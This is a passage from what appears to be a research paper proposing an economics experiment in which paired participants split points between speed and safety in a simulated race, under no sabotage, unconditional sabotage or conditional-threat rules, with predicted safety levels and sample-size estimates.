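| Gürtler and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Fernández Domingos and Han | No | Yes | No |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes, but no control group |

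Chowdhury and Gürtler listed some of the same gaps in 2015. They knew of hardly any experiments on how sabotage interacts with risk. They noted that models of sabotage always assume that somebody wins, whereas an attack in a dangerous race may prevent any launch.

An experiment based on the even race could fill much of the gap. Two participants would each divide 100 points between speed and safety without seeing the other's choice, and a computer would draw the winner and the outcome of the launch according to the even race's rules. If the launch was safe, the winner would receive €20 and the loser €10. If it ended in catastrophe, neither would receive anything. These payoffs correspond to an enmity of one half, so the loser would also benefit from a safe launch.

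The computer would carry out the sabotage. If it struck, it would do so just before the launch, and then neither participant would earn anything. Each person would play under one of three rules:

- No sabotage.
- Unconditional sabotage, with the same chance of attack whatever the winner's safety.
- A conditional threat, with a percentage chance of attack equal to the points that the winner kept out of safety.

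With enmity e, the equilibrium speed is e/(2 + e) under the first two rules and e/(4 + e) under the third.

| Rule | Points for safety | Chance of attack | Risk per launch | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sabotage | 80 | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Unconditional | 80 | 11% | 20% | 18% |
| Conditional | 89 | 11% | 11% | 10% |

The unconditional rule should use the average attack rate that participants experienced under the conditional rule, so that the two groups differ only in whether caution helps. If people facing unconditional attacks chose less safety than people facing no attacks, that would be evidence that danger itself makes people careless, contrary to the neutral case.

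Participants could practise against a computer and then play one race for money. Repeated play would let partners build trust, which two states in a race for a decisive advantage may not have time to do. The instructions should use the same neutral words throughout, given how much the word "sabotage" changed behaviour in Harbring and Irlenbusch's experiment.

If individual choices have a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting a difference of 9 points with 80 per cent reliability takes about 125 people per rule, or 375 in all. But the students in Harbring and Irlenbusch's experiment responded less than half as strongly as theory predicted. If people respond half as strongly as predicted here too, the experiment needs four times as many participants, about 1,500.

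A further group could test the effect of winning by default. After participants had divided their points but before the race, the computer would remove each project with a probability of 20 per cent. If only one project remained, it would launch unopposed. For an even race, the predicted investment in safety is then 86 points. Another group could be allowed to keep some points as cash. This would show whether people who give up on speed become more careful or just stop trying, which the existing contest experiments cannot distinguish.

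Participants could then replace the computer as saboteurs. Each would see a rough measure of the rival's speed and safety and could pay to attack. If they mostly attacked fast rivals, as contestants do in the laboratory, caution would do little to protect fast projects. The experimenters could also vary enmity by changing the loser's payment after a safe launch, to test whether saboteurs spare careful rivals less often when enmity is higher.
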